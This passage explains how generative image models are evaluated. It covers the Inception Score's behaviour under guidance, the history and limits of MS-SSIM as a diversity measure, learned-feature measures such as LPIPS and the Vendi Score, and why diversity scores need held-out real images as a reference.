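Guidance has a large effect on reported scores. *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that standard classifier-free guidance, at moderate strength, raised the Inception Score of SiT-XL, a widely used ImageNet generator, from 125.13 to 258.09. It also improved the model's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance from real images for which lower is better, from 9.41 to 2.15.

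Stronger guidance can raise the Inception Score while making FID worse. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) tested a SiT generator at guidance settings of 1.5 and 7. The stronger setting raised the Inception Score from 254 to 467 but worsened FID from 3.83 to 22.44. A researcher with only the Inception Score would choose the stronger setting, although its images are much further from the real ones by FID.

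### Generators that score above real images

Barratt and Sharma suggested treating the score of a validation set as an upper bound on how well a generator could do, but some generators have since exceeded it. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), real ImageNet validation images score 236.9, and 12 of the 25 generators in the same table score higher. The highest score, 350.2, is for the paper's largest model with rejection sampling, which discards some of the generated images. Without rejection sampling, the model scores 323.1.

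Rejection sampling, which discards some of a generator's output, can alone raise its Inception Score above that of real images. In the same table, it raises the score of an older generator, VQGAN, from 74.3 to 280.3. VQGAN's FID also improves, from 15.78 to 5.20, so the remaining images are probably better on the whole.

The table also lists recall, which measures how much of the range of real images a generator covers. The real validation images have a recall of 0.67, and the model that scored 350.2 has a recall of 0.60. Its images are easier to label than real ones but cover less of that range.

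Scores above 236.9, the score of the real images, are now common. The two one-step generators in *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) score 258.9 and 307.5. Increases beyond the real images' score are hard to interpret, because they may mean only that the generated images have become more stereotypical.

### Why researchers still report it

Researchers still regularly use the score for ImageNet generators, usually alongside other measures. *RenGen* (2026), for example, computes it from 50,000 images, 50 for each class. *Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports it for generators that take an ImageNet label, but uses other measures for those that take a text description. This fits Barratt and Sharma's advice to keep the standard version for generators trained on ImageNet and use a matching classifier for any other dataset.

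The Inception Score remains in use partly because it takes little extra computation. Researchers who compute FID already run the Inception network on their generated images, and *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* obtains the Inception Score from the same run without generating more images. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) criticises the designers of both scores for putting computational efficiency ahead of statistical rigour.

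The score can also separate ImageNet generators that differ greatly in quality. In the *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* table, the early generator VQVAE-2 scores about 45, while scores for four versions of the paper's own model rise with size from 274.4 to 323.1. FID improves in the same order.

*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) makes a more specific case for the Inception Score. The paper is about images that fit no valid class, such as an object that is partly one thing and partly another. A large number of these images lowers the classifier's confidence and therefore the score, so the score is a reasonable indirect measure of the problem. The paper reports it with precision and recall, so that a loss of coverage would also show.

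It is also sensible to report the Inception Score at several guidance strengths. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) plots the score against FID as guidance varies and compares the whole curve with a rival generator's. This prevents either generator from winning just because its developers chose stronger guidance.

The score is much less useful for comparing different kinds of generator. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* also tested two text-to-image systems, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, by asking for "a photo of" each ImageNet class. With 25 steps, they scored 202 to 215 and 116 to 149 respectively, far below the strongly guided SiT generator's 467. But both scored higher than SiT on PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. PickScore is only a stand-in for human judges, and bare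 class names are an unnatural test for systems built to follow detailed descriptions. Still, the result suggests that a generator can score much lower on the Inception Score because its pictures look less like typical ImageNet photographs, rather than because people would like them less.

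## How MS-SSIM became a measure of diversity

The Inception Score largely misses within-class collapse, which researchers can detect only by comparing the generated images with one another. Pixel-by-pixel differences are a poor guide to how alike two images look. Researchers working on image compression had already run into this problem and developed multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM) to deal with it. GAN researchers later used MS-SSIM to measure the diversity of generated images.

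### Comparing a compressed picture with its original

Compression methods such as JPEG shrink image files by discarding detail, and engineers want to predict how much worse the result will look. The traditional measure, mean squared error, averages the squared differences between pixels and does not match perceived quality well. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, assumed that human vision is highly adapted to extracting structure from a scene, so they proposed judging quality by the loss of structural information. They called their index structural similarity, or SSIM.

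SSIM compares two patches, x and y, from the same place in the two pictures. It uses each patch's mean pixel value μ, each patch's standard deviation σ, and the covariance σxy, which is positive when the pixels of both patches tend to get lighter and darker in the same places. There are three terms:

- Brightness: l = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)
- Contrast: c = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)
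- Structure: s = (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3)

The constants keep the terms stable when a denominator is close to zero, as in very dark or flat patches. If L is the range of possible pixel values, then C1 = (0.01L)², C2 = (0.03L)² and C3 = C2/2. For ordinary 8-bit images, L is 255, so the constants are about 6.50, 58.52 and 29.26.

SSIM is the product l × c × s. It equals 1 only if the two patches are identical. Without its constant, the structure term s would be the correlation coefficient between the patches.

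Suppose one patch has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the other has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 40, and their covariance is 400. Then

l = (30,000 + 6.50) / (32,500 + 6.50) = 0.92

c = (1,600 + 58.52) / (2,000 + 58.52) = 0.81

s = (400 + 29.26) / (800 + 29.26) = 0.52

and the product is about 0.39 (0.385 if the terms are not rounded first). Although one patch is half as bright again as the other, brightness costs only 8%. Most of the loss comes from the structure term, because the correlation between the patches is only 0.5.

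To compare whole pictures, the method slides a small window over both one pixel at a time, computes SSIM at every position and averages the results.

### Five resolutions

How visible a detail is depends on the resolution of the display and the viewer's distance from it, so no single resolution suits every situation. In 2003 Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik therefore proposed a multi-scale version in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*. It blurs both pictures slightly, halves their width and height, and repeats this until there are five versions of each. It computes contrast and structure at all five scales but brightness only at the coarsest. The result is

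MS-SSIM = l₅^0.1333 × (c₁s₁)^0.0448 × (c₂s₂)^0.2856 × (c₃s₃)^0.3001 × (c₄s₄)^0.2363 × (c₅s₅)^0.1333

where the subscript 1 stands for the original resolution and 5 for the coarsest. The exponents of the contrast and structure terms add up to 1, apart from rounding, and determine how much each scale counts. If the terms in the worked example were the same at all five scales, MS-SSIM would be 0.41 instead of 0.385, because the brightness term now has an exponent of only 0.1333.

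The table shows how far the MS-SSIM score falls if the product of contrast and structure is halved at only one scale. The last two columns give the image width at each scale for the two sizes most relevant here.

| Scale | Exponent | Effect of halving c × s | 64-pixel picture | 128-pixel picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 0.0448 | −3% | 64 | 128 |
| 2 | 0.2856 | −18% | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.3001 | −19% | 16 | 32 |
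| 4 | 0.2363 | −15% | 8 | 16 |
| 5 (coarsest) | 0.1333 | −9% | 4 | 8 |

The exponents come from an experiment with eight people, including one of the paper's authors. Wang and colleagues took ten greyscale pictures of 64 × 64 pixels and made 60 distorted versions of each, with 12 levels of distortion at each of the five scales. The participants picked one version from each scale so that all five looked equally good. Scales where people tolerated a lot of distortion got small exponents. Wang and colleagues call this approach "still rather crude".

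MS-SSIM worked well for its purpose. On 344 compressed photographs that people had rated, it had a correlation of 0.969 with the ratings, compared with 0.963 for the best single-scale version and 0.905 for a standard measure based on mean squared error. But every comparison was between a picture and a damaged copy of it.

### From damaged copies to unrelated pictures

Odena, Olah and Shlens turned MS-SSIM into a measure of diversity in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2017, first posted in 2016). They had trained GANs to generate all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 128 × 128 pixels, and they checked how often an Inception classifier recognised the intended class. A generator could do very well on this test by memorising one example of each class, so they also computed MS-SSIM for 100 random pairs of generated images from each class and averaged the results. The higher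 the average, the less varied the images in that class.

A hundred pairs are enough for a fairly precise average. The scores of generated pairs within a class had a typical standard deviation of 0.08, so the average has a standard error of about 0.008.

The measure also takes little enough compute to use during training. Odena and colleagues found that the average tended to fall in classes where training succeeded and rose in classes where the generator collapsed. To test how many classes one network could handle, they trained the same design on 10 to 100 classes, with nine random restarts for each number, and always measured the same ten classes. As the number of classes grew, the average quickly passed 0.25, the highest value for any class of real training images. This is one reason they divided ImageNet among 100 separate GANs with ten classes each.

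They admitted that they were "abusing" the metric, since two generated images may be unrelated, but they gave several reasons for thinking this acceptable. One was that pairs with higher scores looked more alike to them. This is the right kind of evidence, but they relied on their own informal impression rather than a test with independent judges.

They also pointed out that they compared only images of the same class, which is closer to the original use, and that the choice of reference image makes no difference. The formula is indeed symmetric. But a compressed photograph lines up with its original pixel for pixel, whereas two different photographs of dogs do not. If a picture of regular stripes moves sideways by half the distance between stripes, its light and dark areas swap and its correlation with the unshifted picture becomes strongly negative. A generator that drew the same dog in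 slightly different positions could therefore appear more varied than it is.

Another reason was that the scores were not "saturated". Odena and colleagues would have been more concerned if most of them had been around 0. Yet the real training images averaged only 0.05 over all classes, compared with 0.18 for the generated ones. Averages this low leave plenty of room to detect a generator that repeats itself, but little room to distinguish between sets that are both about as varied as real photographs.

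Finally, the real images scored as more varied than the generated ones, as expected. A working measure should give this result, but some flawed ones would too, such as one that responded to fine detail rather than variety.

Odena and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores changes viewers hardly care about, such as small differences in contrast. They did not intend MS-SSIM as an estimate of the entropy of the generator's output, which increases with such changes and would be hard to compute. MS-SSIM only partly ignores these changes. Doubling the contrast of a picture while keeping its average brightness and structure lowers its similarity to the original from 1 to about 0.8.

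### Why the score was used for faces and not for CIFAR-10

Rosca and colleagues reversed the scale so that a higher number means more variety. Their sample diversity score is

1 − average MS-SSIM over pairs of images in the set

Their generators did not use class labels, so the researchers could not limit the comparison to pairs from one class. They therefore computed the score only for CelebA, where every image is a face. They explained that the variability between classes would be too high for the score to be useful on a dataset with very distinct classes.

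Averaging similarity over all pairs of images can hide the collapse of a single class. Suppose a generator produces ten classes equally often and one class collapses to a single image. The chance that both images in a random pair come from that class is 1 in 100. Even if the similarity of those pairs rises from 0 to 1, the average over all pairs rises by only 0.01. With class labels, a researcher could compute the average for that class alone and see it rise to 1.

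Using only faces avoids this dilution but not the problem of alignment. The score for CelebA depends partly on the position and size of the faces and on the background. Two portraits of the same person may therefore count as quite different if their backgrounds differ, and portraits of two people may count as similar if they share the same pose and light.

Errors can also raise the diversity score. When Rosca and colleagues added random noise to real images, the set became more diverse by this measure, because noise lowers the structure term in the formula. For example, two patches with standard deviations of 20 and a covariance of 200 have a structure term of 0.53. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 doubles the variance of both patches but leaves their covariance the same on average, so the structure term falls to 0.28. The measured similarity drops even though the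 noise adds no new kind of face.

### Small pictures and negative terms

MS-SSIM was designed for larger pictures than the ones these GANs produced. The usual window is 11 pixels wide, so with five scales a picture must be at least 176 pixels wide for the window to fit in its coarsest version. The CelebA images are 64 pixels wide, so their two coarsest versions, at 8 and 4 pixels, are smaller than the window. These two scales account for 37% of the total exponent for contrast and structure, and brightness is compared only at the coarsest scale. At 128 pixels, the size Odena and colleagues used, only the coarsest scale is too small.

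Software therefore has to adapt MS-SSIM for small pictures by shrinking the window, leaving out the coarsest scales or enlarging the picture first. Each choice gives a somewhat different score.

MS-SSIM needs another rule for negative structure terms because it raises each term to a fractional power. If the covariance in the worked example were −400 instead of 400, the structure term would be −0.45, and a negative number raised to the power 0.2856 is not a real number. Single-scale SSIM doesn't have this problem because it simply becomes negative. The problem rarely matters for a compressed photograph, which closely follows its original. It matters more for unrelated pictures, whose correlation may be positive or negative.

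One solution is to replace negative values with zero. Since MS-SSIM is a product, a zero at any one scale makes the pair's score zero, however similar the pictures are at the other scales. Another is to rescale the terms from −1 to 1 to 0 to 1, but then two uncorrelated patches get 0.5 instead of 0. Wang and colleagues state only that the index cannot exceed 1. Both GAN papers give its range as 0 to 1, which requires a rule like these. Scores from different programs are comparable only if the programs treat small pictures and negative terms the same way.

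### Which losses of variety the score misses

Average MS-SSIM over pairs detects severe collapse well but mild collapse poorly. Suppose a face generator produces only k different pictures, all equally often. Two random outputs are the same picture with probability 1/k. If different pictures have an average MS-SSIM of 0.3, the generator's average is 0.3 + 0.7/k.

| Number of different pictures | Average MS-SSIM | Sample diversity score |
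|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.307 | 0.693 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A generator with only 100 faces would score almost the same as one that never repeated itself.

In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) noticed a similar limit: measures such as MS-SSIM reliably detect large-scale mode collapse but not smaller effects, such as "loss of variation in colors or textures". They did not test this in a separate experiment, but it fits the way the measure works. Wang and colleagues calibrated MS-SSIM on greyscale pictures, so it was never tuned to differences in colour. Two patches of fur from different pictures do not line up hair by hair, so their correlation at fine scales is close to zero whether or not the fur is of the same kind. If a generator gave all its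 animals the same kind of fur, the score would hardly change. The finest scale also has by far the smallest exponent.

Karras and colleagues tested how the score responds to image quality. They trained GANs on CelebA faces and on photographs of bedrooms, both at 128 × 128 pixels, and changed the training method step by step. For each version they averaged MS-SSIM over 10,000 pairs of generated images. They also measured the sliced Wasserstein distance, a quick approximation to the Wasserstein distance, between millions of small patches from generated and training images at several resolutions. A low value means that the two sets of patches look alike and vary in similar ways. The table gives these distances multiplied by 1,000.

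| Training method | Distance, faces | MS-SSIM, faces | Distance, bedrooms | MS-SSIM, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (WGAN-GP) | 9.28 | 0.2854 | 11.25 | 0.0587 |
| With progressive growing | 4.28 | 0.2838 | 7.60 | 0.0615 |
| With much smaller batches as well | 46.23 | 0.4065 | 49.52 | 0.1061 |
| Final version | 2.96 | 0.2828 | 3.31 | 0.0636 |

Progressive growing starts training with tiny images and adds resolution in stages. Cutting the number of images per training step from 64 to 16 made the results look unnatural and clearly worsened both measures. Between the earlier method and the final version, the images became visibly much better and the distance for faces fell by about two thirds, but MS-SSIM hardly changed. Karras and colleagues attributed this to MS-SSIM measuring only how the outputs vary, without comparing them with the training set. The result shows that the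 score can stay nearly the same while quality improves a great deal. It does not prove that the score missed a change in variety, because the two generators may have been about equally varied.

Small differences in MS-SSIM are also hard to interpret. Karras and colleagues tried two ways of letting the discriminator compare images within a batch, both meant to increase variety. Their method lowered the average MS-SSIM for faces from 0.3027 to 0.2950 but raised it for bedrooms from 0.0662 to 0.0671. The older method, from Salimans and colleagues, raised the average for faces to 0.3057 and lowered it for bedrooms to 0.0648.

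### Comparing learned features instead of pixels

Later measures compare features instead of pixels. Features are numbers that a trained neural network computes from an image. They respond to things like fur, wheels or faces, so two pictures can count as similar without matching pixel for pixel.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) is the most direct successor to MS-SSIM. It runs both images through a trained network, often an older image classifier, AlexNet, and adds up the squared differences between their features, using weights learned from human judgements of similarity. LPIPS is a distance, so 0 means the images are the same and larger values mean they differ more. To measure diversity, researchers average it over pairs, as with MS-SSIM. *RAP* (2026), which generates academic posters, uses every pair in the set, while *AtteConDA* (2026) uses random pairs and still reports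 1 − MS-SSIM beside LPIPS.

Averaging LPIPS over pairs does not remove the weakness shown by the generator with 100 faces. The Vendi Score deals with it by looking at all the similarities in a set together. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, give the calculation for a set of n images:

1. Compute the features of each image.
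2. Fill an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, here the cosine of the angle between their features. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself.
3. Divide K by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues and take the exponential:

Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

Like the Inception Score, this is an effective number, but of different images instead of classes. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) uses it on sets of four images, where it ranges from 1 if all four are alike to 4 if they are completely different. For two images with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 when s is 0, about 1.75 when s is 0.5, about 1.22 when s is 0.9, and 1 when the images are identical.

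If a large sample contains 100 different pictures equally often, and different pictures have a similarity of 0, the Vendi Score is 100. It would therefore reveal the limited variety of the generator whose average MS-SSIM looked almost normal. In practice, different faces have similar features, which lowers the score. The score also cannot exceed the number of images in the sample, so a sample of eight images could not distinguish a generator that produces 100 different pictures from one that produces a million.

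### Do the newer measures agree with people?

LPIPS matches human judgements of image similarity moderately well. *CLPIPS* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.432 with human rankings, and 0.524 for a version adapted to human rankings. Both figures concern the similarity of individual images, which is only an input to a judgement about a whole set.

Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026), in *RA-ClipScore*, had 29 people compare sets of images from two generators with real ImageNet photographs and choose the generator that better matched the diversity of the photographs. LPIPS had a correlation of 0.53 with the majority choice, about the same as FID at 0.50. Recall, which measures coverage, had a correlation of only 0.29. But the study covered just 20 classes, so differences of this size could easily be chance. Lu and colleagues had also picked classes with spatial bias, where a generator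 tends to put the object in the same place. This choice favoured the measure they were proposing. They did not include MS-SSIM, so we can't tell from this study whether LPIPS improves on it.

There is more evidence on the Vendi Score. Albuquerque and colleagues collected 24,591 judgements from 20 people on images from five text-to-image systems. For each judgement, a person compared two sets of eight images and decided which was more diverse in one named respect, such as the colour of the apples. Excluding ties, the set people chose also had the higher Vendi Score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement rose to about 80% for the quarter of comparisons in which people saw the clearest difference.

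The choice of features made little difference to overall accuracy. Features from the Inception network worked well for comparing the five systems, probably because systems with low variety usually produced near-identical images. They worked poorly on a test set in which, for example, the background changed while the animal stayed the same. None of the features worked well for identifying when two sets were equally diverse.

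The Vendi Score was often wrong about individual pairs of sets but was more reliable for comparing whole systems. When Albuquerque and colleagues combined the results over all 86 subject-attribute combinations, the automatic rankings did not reverse any conclusion from the human judgements.

Their pilot study suggests that better features alone are not enough, because a judgment of diversity depends on which attribute is being judged. They made sets with a known answer. When the attribute was colour, for example, roses in eight colours counted as diverse and eight kinds of red flower did not. When they didn't tell people which attribute to judge, only 26.7% of the answers for sets of eight were correct. Naming the attribute raised this to 53.3%, and asking people to count the different colours before answering raised it to 77.9%. Someone who calls eight kinds of red flower diverse has given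 a reasonable answer to a vague question, so the 26.7% does not mean that people are bad at seeing variety.

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity for pairs of images. It collected a million human judgements on 25,000 groups of three images and trained a model to measure similarity in the respect that a text prompt specifies, such as lighting or pose. *T-DIG* (2026) computes the Vendi Score from these similarities, which gives an effective number of different poses or kinds of lighting rather than of different images overall.

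A general Vendi Score may reflect some kinds of variety much more than others. *GeoDiv* (2026), which studies how image generators depict different countries, found that the score correlated moderately with variety in the main object, but weakly or very weakly with variety in backgrounds and in signs of wealth or upkeep. These kinds of variety were themselves scored automatically, from a model's answers to questions about each image, so the correlations do not directly show what people would notice.

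Like MS-SSIM, the Vendi Score and average LPIPS use only the generated images, so they can count defects as variety. Albuquerque and colleagues note that a generator could trivially achieve high diversity by producing random noise. They therefore also measured how well the images from three of their systems matched the prompts. Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 all averaged 0.9591 out of 1, although Imagen 3 was significantly more diverse than the other two.

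## Why a diversity score must be read against held-out images

A sample diversity score of 0 means that all the images are the same, but the formula does not show how different the images should be. Rosca and colleagues therefore computed the same score on real images that the generator had not seen in training, to serve as a reference. For CelebA test images, the score is 0.621 (an average MS-SSIM of 0.379). A face generator's score should be close to this value, neither much higher nor much lower.

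### More variety is not always better

Lower similarity between generated images is better only until they differ as much as real images that fit the same prompt. Many papers still treat it as better without limit. For example, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* generates four chest X-rays for each text prompt, averages MS-SSIM over the pairs, and calls lower scores "desirable".

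*MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts* (2025) compares versions of Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image system, on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. For one type of scan, the original system had an average MS-SSIM of 0.06, while four versions fine-tuned on scans had averages between 0.35 and 0.45. The paper describes the original system's images as "highly diverse", but the score is more likely low because the system was not trained on these scans and produced inconsistent, unsuitable images. Without the value for real scans, we also can't tell whether 0.35 or 0.45 is better.

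*Wavelet-Fusion Diffusion Model for Multimodal Brain MRI Synthesis* (2026) concludes that diversity has to be considered together with realism. One of the generators it tests, HA-GAN, had an average MS-SSIM of 0.694, compared with 0.754 for the paper's own model, so HA-GAN's brain scans were more varied. But they were also blurrier and had a worse FID, 1.86 compared with 0.004. (The paper computes FID with a network trained on medical scans, so these values are not comparable with those for photographs.) The generator with the lowest MS-SSIM, 0.593, often produced stripes and other texture errors. However, the paper's main table has no row for real scans, so a reader can't tell whether 0.754 is itself too high.

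### Faces above and below the reference value

The clearest evidence comes from the CelebA experiments of Fedus and colleagues. They trained each kind of GAN with all 27 combinations of three generator learning rates, three discriminator learning rates and three noise input sizes. They then compared each run's diversity with the test value of 0.621.

They also reported the noise baseline of Rosca and colleagues, in which real faces scored higher with added noise. The networks used pixel values from −1 to 1, so the noise's standard deviation of 0.1 was 5% of the full range.

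WGAN-GP scored above the test value at most settings, including those whose pictures did not look like faces. Most runs of the non-saturating GAN and its variants scored below the test value, which Fedus and colleagues took as a sign of mode collapse. If higher scores had counted as better, the runs that produced no recognisable faces would have ranked above many that produced good ones.

Both papers therefore ranked runs by their distance from the reference value. WGAN-GP came close to that value at more settings than the non-saturating variants did, though it usually overshot. The ranking also identified the worst failures, as both DRAGAN-NS runs that collapsed on CelebA were among that model's five furthest from the reference value.

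The distance from the reference value doesn't show the direction of the error. Runs scoring 0.600 and 0.642 are equally far from a reference value of 0.621, but the first may be repeating images and the second may be producing broken ones. It is better to report the score itself beside the reference value.

Whether a diversity score falls above or below the reference value is only a clue to what is wrong with the images. Noise lowers the similarity between pictures, and blur can raise it by removing fine details that do not line up from one picture to the next. A score below the reference value may therefore mean that the faces are too smooth, rather than too few distinct faces.

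Two errors can also cancel. Suppose a generator produces only eight faces. Two random outputs show the same face one time in eight, so the average similarity is 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.379 = 0.457, and the diversity score is 0.543. Suppose the generator also adds fresh noise to every output, which reduces every similarity by 17%. The average similarity falls to 0.379 and the diversity score rises to 0.621, the same as for real faces.

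Choosing the best runs by their distance from the test value creates a smaller problem. If a researcher picks the ten closest of 27 runs, those ten will look good partly because of how they were picked. The researcher can avoid this by using validation images to choose the runs and test images to report the result.

### One threshold for a thousand classes

A reference value can also be too lenient, as it was when Odena and colleagues tested their ImageNet models. They used 0.25, the average MS-SSIM of the least varied real class, as the threshold for all 1,000 classes, and 847 generated classes fell below it. Their paper describes these classes, 84.7% of the total, as having diversity comparable to real data.

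That conclusion doesn't follow from the count. With an average of only 0.05, the typical real class was far more varied than the threshold required. Consider a class whose real images have an average similarity of 0.05. A generator that drew only five pictures of this class, each as different from the others as real images are, would have an average similarity of

1/5 + 4/5 × 0.05 = 0.24

and would pass. The threshold also depends on a single class. If someone added a class of nearly identical photographs to ImageNet, the threshold would rise and more generated classes would pass, although the generator had not changed.

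The threshold seems to detect severe failures. Odena and colleagues measured how often an Inception classifier gave generated images their intended label. Its accuracy was 1% or lower in 74% of the classes with similarity scores of 0.25 or higher, and above 1% in 78% of the classes with lower scores. But 1% is a very low standard, given that the same classifier recognised 81% of real images at this resolution.

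A fairer test would compare each class with its own real images. Odena and colleagues had the numbers for this, and their plot of the 1,000 classes includes a line where the real and generated averages are equal. They also had enough pairs. The scores of real pairs had a typical standard deviation of 0.06, slightly below the 0.08 for generated pairs. With 100 pairs from each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

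√(0.08² + 0.06²) / √100 = 0.01

If the average similarity between a class's generated images exceeds that between its real images by more than about 0.02, the generated images are probably less varied than they should be. The averages across all classes are 0.18 for generated images and 0.05 for real ones, a gap of 0.13.

### Real and generated brain scans side by side

*FlowLet* (2026) is one of the few recent papers to report MS-SSIM for both real and generated images. It introduces a generator that turns noise into a three-dimensional brain scan over a chosen number of steps. The generator's variants follow different paths from noise to scan. The real scans come from two groups of healthy people whose scans were not used to train the generator. The table also includes BrainSynth, the competing model with the lowest average similarity.

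| Scans | FID (lower is better) | Average MS-SSIM | Diversity (1 − MS-SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, held-out set (757 scans) | 0.0069 | 0.9233 | 0.077 |
| Real, external set (956 scans) | 0.0018 | 0.9194 | 0.081 |
| BrainSynth | 0.3454 | 0.9346 | 0.065 |
| FlowLet, rectified path, 10 steps | 0.2981 | 0.9508 | 0.049 |
| FlowLet, trigonometric path, 10 steps | 0.2854 | 0.9660 | 0.034 |
| FlowLet, conditional path, 10 steps | 0.3098 | 0.9707 | 0.029 |
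| FlowLet, trigonometric path, 1 step | 0.3292 | 0.9211 | 0.079 |

Real brain scans, like the generated ones, are very similar to one another by this measure. FlowLet's data preparation removes the skull, scales every brain to fit a common template and leaves a large empty background. Without the first two rows, a reader might take 0.97 as a sign of complete collapse, since the real faces in CelebA average only 0.379.

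The real values also show that the differences between generators are larger than they look. Diversity is 1 minus the average, so an average of 0.9707 gives a diversity of 0.029, which is 62% lower than the real scans' 0.077 (from an average of 0.9233). The rectified version is 36% lower than the real scans, and BrainSynth is 15% lower. The paper compares FlowLet's diversity mainly with that of rival generators, and takes its comparable or better results as evidence against mode collapse. Compared with the real scans, every ten-step version of FlowLet is clearly too uniform.

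Some of the extra similarity could come from the generated scans being smoother rather than from repeated anatomy. In a separate analysis, they had 28% less energy than real scans in the parts of the signal that carry fine detail.

The last row shows why the reference value is not enough on its own. With a single step, the trigonometric version had an average similarity of 0.9211, between the two real values, but its FID was 0.3292, worse than the 0.2854 it had with ten steps. Someone who chose the number of steps by diversity alone would pick one step and get scans that are further from the real data.

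The paper describes the real values as comparisons between each set and a larger merged collection of real scans, whereas the generated values are averages within one generated set. This weakens the comparison because, if the real values pair scans from two collections, differences between the collections could make real scans look slightly more varied than they would within one set. However, the two real sets give nearly the same result, which makes a large error less likely.

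### Making the comparison fair

The real and generated sets should have the same mix of subjects. In FlowLet's external set, the average similarity was 0.9348 among scans of people aged 15 to 30 and 0.9212 among scans of those aged 65 to 80. The average across all ages was lower than in any of the three age groups the paper reports, probably because people of different ages differ more. A generator asked only for young brains would therefore look too uniform compared with real scans of all ages. FlowLet's paper repeats its evaluation within age groups for this reason. For a dataset such as ImageNet, the equivalent is to compare class by class.

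The generated and held-out images also need the same preparation and resolution. The two papers on brain scans both test an older generator called WDM, but its average similarity is 0.9456 in one and 0.733 in the other. FlowLet's paper scales each brain to a template and uses volumes of 91 × 109 × 91 points. *Wavelet-Fusion Diffusion Model* only rotates and shifts each brain, and uses 192 × 224 × 160 points. WDM was also trained on different collections of scans, which could have contributed to the difference. Still, a reference value from one paper would be useless in the other.

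Even within one dataset, the reference value depends on how the images are prepared. *HUydra* (2026), which generates CT scans of the chest, uses the full range of tissue densities and four narrower ranges. Everything outside a range becomes uniformly black or white. Two chests can therefore look much more alike in one range than in another, so each range needs its own reference value. If a researcher shrinks the real photographs or saves them as compressed files, the generated images should also go through those steps where possible.

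The number of images affects the precision of the average. Unlike the Inception Score, average MS-SSIM over pairs of separately drawn images has no systematic error in small samples, but it can be less precise than the number of pairs suggests. Fedus and colleagues used every pair of images from five batches. With 64 images per batch, their batch size in training, this gives 320 images and 51,040 pairs. These pairs are not independent, since one unusual face affects 319 of them. The standard error is approximately

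2σ / √n

where n is the number of images and σ is the standard deviation, from image to image, of an image's average similarity to all the others. Suppose σ is 0.04. With 320 images, the standard error is about 0.0045. Treating the pairs as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.08, would give 0.0004, which is far too small.

In practice, repeating the measurement is easier. *HUydra* draws 256 generated images, averages over all 32,640 pairs, and does this five times. FlowLet's paper uses 100 bootstrap resamples, which are sets drawn with replacement from the original images. A resample contains some images more than once, so the calculation should skip any pair of an image and its own copy. Including these pairs would raise the average for 320 faces by about 0.002. The real images need an error estimate too, because the reference value is also an average over a sample. These error estimates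 don't include the variation from training the generator again.

Finally, the real images should be held out from training. A training set may contain near-duplicates, such as several photographs of one scene, and a generator that reproduces them would match the training set's diversity by copying. Held-out images help only if they are not near-duplicates of training images. *HUydra* uses many slices from each chest scan, and neighbouring slices look almost the same, so it assigns each patient's slices to either the training set or the test set.

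### A hundred faces can match the reference value

A generator can meet all these conditions, match the reference value and still have very few images. For the generator with k equally likely pictures, whose average similarity hardly changes once k is large, the diversity score is

(1 − 1/k)(1 − s)

where s is the average similarity of different pictures.

Let s be the average similarity between two real images, so that real images have a diversity score of 1 − s. If a generator produces only k distinct pictures, and these differ from one another as much as real images do, its score is lower by a fraction 1/k. For CelebA, s is 0.379, so real faces score 0.621. With k = 100, the generator's average similarity is 0.385 and its diversity score is 0.615.

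A larger sample of outputs would measure this difference of 0.006 more precisely, but it would not settle the matter, because some groups of 100 faces are more alike than others. With σ = 0.04, the formula for the standard error gives 0.008 for a random group of 100, which is larger than the difference. So a generator that reproduced 100 real photographs could easily score above the test value.

The more training images a generator memorises, the less its copying affects the diversity score. Replaying 100,000 training faces equally often would lower the score by only 0.000006. Held-out images provide a reference value for judging how diverse the output is, but comparing the score with that value does not test for copying.

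Looking at the closest pairs of images reveals some of what the average over all pairs hides. Hosseini and Serag (2025), in *Is synthetic data generation effective in maintaining clinical biomarkers?*, used SSIM to find the closest match for each synthetic image among the other synthetic images. They did the same for real images and expected the two sets of SSIM values to be similar. This check would easily expose the generator with 100 faces. In a sample of 320 outputs, about 96% would have at least one exact duplicate, while real photographs would have almost none. The synthetic and real samples must be the same size, because an image is more likely to have a close match in a larger sample.

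The check would usually fail for the generator with 100,000 faces, because a sample of 320 outputs would contain only about 0.5 repeated pairs on average. A researcher has to compare this generator's outputs with the training images to catch it. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) trains a network, DeepSSIM, to recognise copied medical scans even when they are misaligned with the originals. On chest X-rays, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed copies and false alarms, was about 77% for aligned pairs and 76% for misaligned ones. DeepSSIM was the best of the methods tested on misaligned pairs, but it still made many mistakes.

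## How an independent critic is trained and read

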